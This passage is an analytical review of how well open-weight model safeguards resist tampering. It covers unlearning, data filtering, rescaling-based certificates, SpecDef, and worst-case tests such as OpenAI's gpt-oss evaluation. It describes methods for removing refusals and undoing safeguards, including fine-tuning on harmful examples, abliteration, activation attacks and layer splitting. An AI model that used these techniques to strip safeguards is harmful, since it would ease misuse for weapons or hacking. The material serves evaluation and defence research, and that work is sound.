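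Methods from 2026 mostly try to make relearning harder without starting from scratch. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* adds its defence to NPO on Zephyr-7B and attacks the model with 60 examples from the WMDP biology forget set. After the attack, the unlearning effectiveness score (higher is better) is 0.64, compared with 0.37 for NPO alone. The gain is clear, but an attack with 60 examples is very small. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes another defence, says researchers still poorly understand why unlearned models relearn so easily.

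*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes RMU and NPO as true erasure. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it. That standard might suit a model behind a company's interface, but it is too weak for an open-weight model, whose users can change the weights. The optimised prompt that took RMU to 53.9% makes it doubtful that RMU meets even this standard.

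### What "unlearned" should commit a developer to

Deeb and Roger recommend that developers say whether they mean to remove knowledge or to make it harder to reach. They accept that safety may not require removal. A developer who only hides the knowledge has to support a claim about how hard that protection is to break, as with any other safeguard.

A developer who claims to have removed knowledge should run the held-out-facts test on knowledge from pretraining, with several question formats and a wide search of training settings. The results should include the original model and one that never learned the facts. Where no such model exists, the developer could estimate its score using similar facts that became public after the original model's training data ended. The developer should also report attempts to recover the answers by changing activations, because these need little or no new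 information. After unlearning without distillation, much of the knowledge probably remains. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone standard unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and suggest that there may be basic limits to what training can remove once a model has learned it.

Even if the model passes all these tests, an attacker could still train it on published papers. The developer therefore also has to measure how much data and training it takes to restore the knowledge.

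## Models never taught the dangerous material, and what theory can certify

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Testing this approach is expensive because researchers have to train two models from scratch, one with the material and one without it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, and reported more resistance to fine-tuning than any earlier defence had shown.

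### Filtering 550 billion tokens

The training data was mostly English web text. The last 50 billion tokens included extra scientific papers and practice questions. The filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of biology papers collected by the makers of WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
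2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the remaining documents and removes those that resemble the WMDP papers.

About 91% of documents passed the first stage, so the slower classifier processed only the other 9%. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

For the main "strong filter" model, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document that the term search flagged, which was 8.4% of the web text and 9.4% of the final-phase data. In tests on labelled documents, the search caught 98% of the relevant papers, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. For a "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 5.0% of the documents.

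For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, to the unfiltered model. They used it alone and with latent adversarial training, which trains the model against attacks on its activations.

### A test that rewards the longest answer

O'Brien and colleagues found a flaw in the WMDP biology questions. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. All three got the same 405 questions right in this way, almost a third of the test.

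The team therefore used two stricter versions. One drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The other hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model considers most likely as a continuation of the question. The table gives percentage scores before any attack:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
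| The 405 easily guessed questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The strong-filter model did no better than chance when the options were hidden. On the 868 questions, it still scored almost ten points above chance, perhaps because some shortcuts remained or because knowledge of ordinary biology helped it rule out wrong answers.

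The flaw also affects how to read scores from other studies. If fine-tuning raises a model from 25% to 45%, it may only have learned to guess well. Recoveries above 60%, such as those from TAR, are harder to explain this way. A developer who promises that no attacker can get a model above 50% on WMDP should use the screened questions, since a model might exceed 50% on the full set with little knowledge of the subject.

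A model can also score low because it is unused to multiple-choice tests. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 practice documents. Both improved by about two points on the screened questions, so unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the gap between them.

### What the attacks recovered

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Harmless text had restored answers in many unlearned models, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

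The filtered models held up better than the models with circuit breaking against the longer attack described earlier, which used up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of WMDP papers. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed existing post-training defences by more than a factor of ten.

The filtered models resisted attacks on their activations less well than other kinds of tampering. These attacks raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, though not their scores when the options were hidden. The team suspects that the attacks made the models better at guessing. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to these attacks and to prompts containing 16 worked examples.

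The models were also weak by 2025 standards. The unfiltered one scored 43.2% on the 868 screened questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would with a more capable model. Such a model might also learn faster from the attacker's papers.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a large attack, but they expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous data may be even harder to assemble.

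The team also tried to strengthen the filter with false biology. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers to include errors and mixed the results into the final training phase. This gave no clear protection beyond filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. Text that merely sounds like biology may have helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

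A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology paper abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how a model processes dangerous text from any source.

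No model, including those with both defences, resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. The combination is realistic, since many people already connect language models to search tools. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it directly, so the model may add little. A more capable model could still help by explaining and combining several papers, which their test did not measure.

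Filtering also does much less to preserve refusals. The team attacked two small models from another project, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and was easier to break with prompts full of examples. Refusing or complying is a general habit a model can learn from very little text, whereas technical facts appear in a small share of documents, which filtering can remove.

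Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of the research. Removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to produce durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or a narrow scientific topic does not. A filter in OpenAI's gpt-oss also had little effect. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for computer security, where attack and defence depend on much of the same knowledge.

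### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Some of the clearest failures of filtering come from models of biological sequences. Evo 2 is trained on DNA in roughly the way a language model is trained on text. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a retrospective by one of the model's developers, calls the February 2025 version the largest fully open biological AI model to that date. The developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. At release the model was poor at predicting such genomes and the effects of mutations in them.

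In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on viral genomes. They first trained it on most of the species in a genus and tested it on one they held back. Within 50 steps, it predicted the held-back species about as well as the harmless DNA from its original training. This took 0.72 hours on an H100 chip, or about $2 at the rental price given earlier. Holding back a whole genus made the task much harder. In one viral family, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

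The team also compared the model's ranking of viral mutations with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without such a filter. The fine-tuning took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $85. But a correlation that low accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues describe the recovered abilities as limited and not readily exploitable.

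They reached almost the same correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning, by training a simple probe on Evo 2's activations and 5,600 laboratory measurements. They took this as a sign that the model already contained the knowledge. However, the same method reached about 0.10 with Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on genomes, so much of the result may come from the measurements used to train the probe.

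Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viruses and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Neither study could measure how much of the filter's effect it had reversed, because no version of Evo 2 had been trained with the viruses included.

### Protein models trained with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a standard protein collection, then trained matching models on data without viral proteins or their close relatives.

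Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their predictions of other proteins. The effect grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses. For the largest models, filtering lowered the average correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.124.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. At three billion parameters, this took 14 to 24 billion billion arithmetic operations and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a bigger obstacle in much larger models. The team trained only one model of each kind and measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to make anything harmful.

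This looks like the opposite of the *Deep Ignorance* result, but the attacks were very different. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, the protein attack used 0.25% to 0.42% of the pretraining compute, while the longest attack on *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06%. Maiwald and colleagues could also train on all the proteins that the filter had removed, because those are public. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed more than 34 million web documents, and the attackers trained on about 24,500 papers. The published runs don't rule out that a larger attack with more of the missing text would restore much more knowledge.

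When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the model got worse at predictions for those families and stayed about as good at the rest. Good predictions for a family therefore seem to require data from that family. This supports controls on data, because an attacker who can't get the data may not recover much of the lost ability.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that data filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, which would reduce the skill an attacker needs.

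### Recovery time and certificates

All of this evidence comes from attacks, and failed attacks can't establish a lower bound on the resources needed to break a safeguard. A mathematical proof could establish one, and Rosati and colleagues examined whether removing information from a model can provide such a bound.

They define recovery time for a particular attack on a particular model. The definition fixes the attacker's training data, the rule for updating the weights and a threshold *ε* for the model's error on the harmful task. Then:

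recovery time = the smallest number of updates after which the average error is at most *ε*

A certificate is a guaranteed lower bound, calculated from the released model, on the recovery time of any attack in a stated family. A certificate of 5,000 would mean that no attack in the family could succeed in fewer than 5,000 updates.

Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about a dangerous subject is not guaranteed to have a long recovery time. They measure information in two ways, both using mutual information, and the result holds when either measure or both are zero. For filtering, they measure how much information the weights contain about the removed dataset. This is zero if training never used that dataset and nothing else in training depended on it. For unlearning, they measure how much information the model's internal representations contain about the correct answers.

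### The same behaviour at different speeds

Part of the argument is that two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. For example, a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, might multiply its input by *a* × *b*. A version with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and a version with *a* = 8 and *b* = 1/8 both multiply the input by 1, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

Now suppose an attacker trains both to give a larger output:

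1. The gradient for each weight depends on the other weight. Increasing *a* slightly raises the product by *b* times as much, and increasing *b* raises it by *a* times as much.
2. With an update of 0.001 times the gradient, the first version moves to 1.001 and 1.001, and its product becomes about 1.002.
3. In the second version, *a* hardly changes, but *b* rises from 0.125 to 0.133. The product becomes about 1.064.

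The second version has moved about 32 times as far in one update. Real language models allow the same kind of rescaling because their attention layers compute two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, and use only the products of the two. Anyone can multiply the query weights by 8 and divide the key weights by 8 without changing any output. This takes one pass through those weights and needs no data or training.

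Rescaling leaves the information in the model unchanged, so a certificate based only on information must give every rescaled version the same minimum recovery time. That minimum can't exceed the recovery time of the version that recovers fastest. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the queries and keys of a very small language model by 32 after unlearning, which cut its recovery time from 280 updates to 25, although they made this comparison with only one seed.

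This limit would not matter if even the fastest version were slow. To close that gap, Rosati and colleagues construct a model that contains no information about the answer but recovers in a single update:

1. The input *X* is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is *X* itself.
2. The model predicts *a* × *X*, and the developer releases it with *a* = 0. It outputs 0 for every input, so it reveals nothing about the answer.
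3. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², because *X*² is always 1. At *a* = 0 its gradient is −1.
4. One update with a step size of 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the error drops to zero.

The developer could train other weights in the same model on safe data to make it useful for something else. The model would then be a case of perfect filtering, because the developer never used the harmful data. A certificate that depends only on how much information the model contains about the harmful data must also hold for this model, so when that amount is zero, it can't guarantee that tampering takes more than one update.

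The model recovers so quickly because it already receives *X* in a convenient form and only has to start using it. A filtered language model may similarly have learned enough ordinary biology to pick up the dangerous parts quickly, though the proof does not show that it has. The proof rules out a universal guarantee, and Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks in practice.

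### Rescaling the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the rescaling to the strong-filter and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each one for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 questions they had held back. The table gives averages over three seeds:

| Model | Query scaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
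|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strong filter | None | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter | × 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | ÷ 24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues call the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", where "parameterization" means the choice among equivalent sets of weights.

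That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, which differed from the original attack in almost every respect:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | About 24,500 biology papers | 1,173 WMDP questions with answers |
| Length | 10,000 steps of 16 passages | 293 steps of 4 questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00025 |
| Runs on each model | Two full, two low-rank | Three full |
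| Test questions | Two sets screened for shortcuts | 100 from the unscreened set |

The held-back questions are the better measure, since a model can memorise the training questions. Rescaling closed about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the held-back questions, leaving a gap of six points. With 100 questions and three seeds, a gap that size could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real difference remained.

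The unscreened questions are a bigger problem. Without rescaling, the filtered model scored 45.3%, almost exactly the score from always choosing the longest answer. With rescaling it scored 54.0%, about the same as the three larger models scored without seeing the questions. Training on the test's own questions readily teaches a model the test's shortcuts, so some of the recovery may not come from knowledge of biology. Repeating the experiment with the 868 screened questions would help settle this.

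The effect of rescaling also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent, for which their analysis of rescaling is exact. O'Brien and colleagues originally trained the models with Adam, which adjusts the size of the update for each weight separately. In the example with two weights, an optimiser that moved both by the same amount would reduce the faster version's advantage from about 32-fold to 4-fold. Rescaling might therefore make less difference in an attack that uses Adam.

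The experiment also leaves out the unfiltered model with its queries multiplied by 8. If rescaling speeds up that model too, filtering could still give an advantage when the attacker uses the best scaling for each model. Rosati and colleagues' own argument implies that the comparison should be between the fastest version of each.

The experiment gives testers another reason to distrust slow relearning as evidence of resistance. A developer could make an ordinary model look resistant, deliberately or by accident, just by rescaling its weights. Testers should therefore try several scalings of the released weights, as well as several optimisers and learning rates.

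An earlier re-test supports the same conclusion. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked the strong-filter model and several unlearned or otherwise defended Llama models at different learning rates. At a rate of 0.00001, the filtered model scored only 47.6% on the WMDP biology questions after 510 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. The Llama models, whose defences were added after training, took 20 to 66 steps at that rate, so filtering still did best, but by much less than a factor of ten. The filtered model's starting score of 40.8% suggests that this test also used the unscreened questions.

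### Guarantees that slow training itself

If removing information can't guarantee slow recovery, a developer could try to control the speed of training directly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues do this by changing the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss's slope changes as the weights move.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent overshoots further with every step in the steep direction unless the step size is below 2/1,000,000. Even at that limit, each step covers 0.0002% of the remaining distance in the gentle direction, so halving that distance takes about 350,000 steps.

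For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients has this guarantee:

number of steps = √(2 · *L* · *d*² / *ε*) − 1

Here *L* is the largest curvature, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and *ε* is the error the attacker will accept. Multiplying the curvature by 10,000 therefore multiplies the formula's number of steps by about 100. That many steps is enough even in the worst case, but a particular attack may need fewer, so a larger number doesn't by itself certify that the safeguards resist tampering.

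SpecDef, a method from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, relies on singular values, the factors by which a matrix of weights stretches its input in different directions. The developer chooses a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a large number and inserts an extra layer next to each chosen layer to cancel the change. The model still gives the same answers, but the loss now has extreme curvature. Large training steps therefore wreck the model, so an attacker has to take steps so small that the computer's limited precision makes the updates useless. Applying the method to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

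In tests on an unlearned Llama model, the team multiplied singular values in five layers by 10,000. Every fine-tuning run, across all five learning rates and all three seeds, damaged the model before it could relearn the biology answers. Three optimisers designed to cope with curvature also failed once the multiplier was high enough. Scores on ordinary tests changed by about one point at most.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker by enlarging the gradients, which speeds up learning. On the 20-billion-parameter model, low-rank fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took 580 steps to reach 60% without the defence. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs took about 16 steps on average and ended at 67%, although at least one damaged the model's fluency.

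The guarantee also assumes that the attacker trains the weights in the form in which the developer released them. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge each extra layer with the one it compensates for, which would undo the defence. A developer might try to disguise the extra layers, but the team proves that a more general attack would still work. The attacker splits each defended layer into *k* layers that together do the same job, and the largest singular value falls from *M* to its *k*-th root:

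*M* → *M*^(1/*k*)

If the developer has raised a singular value to 10,000, the attacker can reduce it to 10 by splitting the layer into four. If the developer raises it to a trillion, the attacker needs twelve layers to get the same result. The attacker's model therefore grows only in proportion to *k*, even when the singular value grows enormously. In the team's experiments, biology scores recovered within a few steps once the attacker had added enough layers, but the team had only enough computing power to test this on one defended layer of the Llama model.

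The team also proves that, under standard assumptions about how neural networks are built, large singular values are the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the model's behaviour the same. Other defences that work by raising the curvature therefore have the same weakness. A certificate for this kind of defence could cover only attackers who don't restructure the model, and would not cover attacks that need no training, such as putting the missing facts in the prompt.

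Rosati, Zeng and colleagues see more promise in preventing accidental misuse. But SpecDef slows training on any data, harmless or harmful, so a company that wants to adapt the model to its own documents faces the same barrier as an attacker.

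## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

Cheap attacks have broken most of the safeguards that developers add after training, so a developer may prefer to plan for failure and run a worst-case capability test before release. If the model gives little help with a weapon even after testers remove its safeguards and train it for the task, the case for release doesn't depend on the safeguards.

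This argument needs a threshold, *T*, the score at which the model would become dangerous. If *C* is the highest score that the developer's own attackers reach, the case for release is

*C* + *m* < *T*

where *m* is an allowance for what better attackers might add. *C* comes from a finite search, so someone else may do better, just as in a test of tamper resistance. But the error is easier to allow for. A new trick for removing refusals can suddenly make a safe-looking model dangerous, whereas it changes nothing about a model that the developer tested without refusals. The remaining uncertainty is how much ability further training can add, and a company that trains its own models should know more about that than most attackers do.

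The developer can also compare *C* with *B*, the score of the best model that people can already download. The difference, *C* − *B*, roughly measures marginal risk. It can be small even when *C* is above the danger threshold, so the two comparisons can support opposite decisions.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

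The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores on biology risk tests. The training data combined public question sets, including the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry, with OpenAI's unpublished datasets. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also built a dataset to train that skill.

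They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed-weight model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

### The biology results

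The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong" expert is one at the 80th percentile of those tested.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
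| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% (strong), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (strong) | Below both | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (strong) | Below | Clearly above all three |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card's results, which are for the final version of gpt-oss instead of a slightly earlier one, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average.

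The long-answer test shows why it matters to remove the safeguards before testing. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, but the fine-tuned model did better than the experts. Testing only the released model would have revealed nothing about its knowledge.

### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues gave the model a computer terminal with security tools and a web browser. They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. The final test used professional-level challenges kept out of training and five simulated computer networks.

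The training barely helped. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model card puts it three percentage points below o3's. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks.

The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its performance. Browsing provided useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other techniques, including training on successful solutions by a stronger model, added at most four points.

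Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve more of the professional challenges with repeated attempts, reaching 75% if it had 367 tries at each. A well-funded attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of software could make that many attempts, but someone trying to enter a live system unnoticed probably could not.

### Half the biology data

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. The two models did about equally well on biology after the researchers removed refusals from both.

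This doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* results, because O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter flagged, while halving a dataset can leave many other documents that teach the same facts. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that hid a small effect.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is plausible for the datasets OpenAI halved, but the comparison provides little evidence about documents the filter removed completely. They did not try putting those documents back, which they list as one way an attacker might get further than they did.

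### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after the attack. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI therefore had arguments about both absolute danger and marginal risk.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. The other models' worst-case abilities were probably greater than their scores indicate, so this comparison is more likely to overstate the added risk than understate it.

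But two models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to misuse. The larger gpt-oss model can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so people who cannot afford to run a much larger model can use it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not account for how easy a model is to use or fine-tune.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. The model accepts text, images and audio, and has 975 billion parameters. Even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory.

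Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out worst-case capabilities. The internal tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to apply that knowledge, and harmful requests in 17 languages. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

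The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use. It says a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient".

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that the tests for weapons and hacking included "refusal-suppressed variants" but gives no scores for them, so its readers cannot estimate *C* or tell how much room it leaves for stronger attacks. The card's general test scores do make the conclusion plausible. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Inkling scored 87.2%, while five other open models scored between 86.7% and 91.1%.

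Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk. Its stated conclusion would still be true even if Inkling and the other open models all exceeded a danger threshold.

### What other developers have published

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* criticized developers' testing based on what three of them had disclosed by July 2025. Meta said it had tested its Llama models for weapons risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported a short test of whether Qwen2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. None of the three reported a test with the safeguards removed.

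Meta has since published much more in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares a 32-billion-parameter open-weight programming model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. The new model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the others solved 7 to 11. Meta concluded that releasing the new model would not add significant risk.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests, though it says it intends to explore such tests in future. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak because non-experts can download a model that an expert has altered.

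Testing models with their refusals in place can also distort the comparison. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge without attempting it, which may have lowered its score. The new model's marginal risk looks larger than it is if refusals lower the older model's score, and smaller if they lower the new model's. Removing refusals from both models would avoid both errors.

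### Measuring the safety gap

Developers without OpenAI's resources can run a simpler test with the Safety Gap Toolkit, free software that removes a model's refusals and measures the model before and after. It can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, by fine-tuning it on harmless data, or by abliteration.

The toolkit estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

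accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

The requests come from a separate set of 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is the difference between the model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed. For example, a model that gets 85% on WMDP and answers 4% of the requests scores 0.03. If it answers 95% of them once the safeguards are removed, it scores 0.81, even though its WMDP accuracy is still 85%.

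In tests on older Llama and Qwen models, the gap grew with model size. The Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at one billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, so their effective capability stayed low at every size. A developer who tested them only with the safeguards in place would have missed the growing danger.

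The measure is crude, since a model that answered every request by guessing would still score 0.25. The measure also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones. The toolkit removes refusals without training the model for a dangerous task or giving it a browser, so its results are closer to what a casual attacker would get than to the worst case.

### Did the developer train hard enough?

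A company that wants to release a model has little incentive to make it look dangerous. The company might train for too short a time or use poor data, then report that it found nothing alarming.

OpenAI at least assumed a powerful attacker. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would cost about $6.2 million at the $2.95 an hour given earlier. Even a $1 million budget would therefore buy about 16% of the original training compute, far more than any attack described in earlier sections used. But this is the budget OpenAI assumed for the attacker, and OpenAI says in the model card that it left estimating the cost of adversarial fine-tuning for later.

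Wallace and colleagues admit that their datasets were small and incomplete and that their tools were simple. Their score would be more convincing if it had stopped rising with extra effort, as with a red team's search. Their gpt-oss study has some evidence of this, since taking the most common of many answers did not help in biology and several extra techniques did little in cybersecurity.

The allowance needed also depends on how close the model is to the threshold. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a score just below o3's may leave little room for error. METR also notes that the attacker OpenAI imagined does not cover cases such as a biology start-up heavily retraining the model and then publishing the new weights.

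### Test scores and real help

Like WMDP, most of the biology tests use harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous work, so a score may overstate or miss the help a novice would get from the model.

A developer can reduce this problem by testing steps that an attacker cannot avoid. For example, experiments often go wrong, so a novice may get stuck if their assistant cannot diagnose mistakes, even if the assistant answers textbook questions well. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues treat failure on the simulated networks as strong evidence that a model lacks essential skills, though success would not prove that it could carry out a real attack.

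The biology conclusion therefore depends heavily on the two protocol tests, where gpt-oss did worse than the experts. Expert performance may also be the wrong standard, because High capability is about help for novices, and a model that finds fewer errors than a good scientist could still find many more than a novice working alone. A controlled comparison of novices working with and without the model would measure that help more directly.

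### Tools that appear after release

After release, people can connect a model to better software, including tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. Wallace and colleagues report that removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology, so a test without a browser would have underestimated the risk.

The developer can test with the best tools available and leave a larger safety margin for future ones. By the time much better tools exist, attackers may well have better open models too, and little reason to use the old one. But the old release would then look harmless only by comparison with newer ones, which may be dangerous themselves.

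### A baseline that keeps rising

The baseline rose even while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Other developers then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which became part of the evidence that gpt-oss would add little. By May 2026, Meta was using gpt-oss, among other models, to show that another release would add little.

General abilities rose quickly over the same period. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools in August 2025. The Inkling model card, published eleven months later, reports 29.7% for Inkling and 40.1% for GLM 5.2, another open model. The test conditions may have differed, but a new model could clearly be far more capable than gpt-oss without being the best open model available.

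Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks the danger threshold and the best open model scores 40. Seven developers then release models that each score three points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added only three points, but the seventh model scores 61. A fixed threshold set five points below the danger threshold would have stopped the fifth release, which scored 55. Nobody can recall the models already released, so the baseline never falls.

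Marginal risk still matters to a single developer, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But low marginal risk for each release doesn't establish that the combined effect of many releases is acceptable, which is why Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### Above the threshold

Once a model's danger without safeguards exceeds *T*, the same test becomes evidence against release. The developer could still argue that equally dangerous models are already available. Otherwise, to justify release, it has to show that attackers lack the resources to remove the safeguards.

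The test must then measure how well the safeguards resist the attack. If the developer relies on data filtering, for instance, the attackers should try to teach the model the missing material and report how capable it becomes at each cost. Results below *T* at every cost within the attacker's budget would support the claim, though the testers may have missed a stronger attack. Refusals that an attacker can remove with 51 examples would add almost no support.

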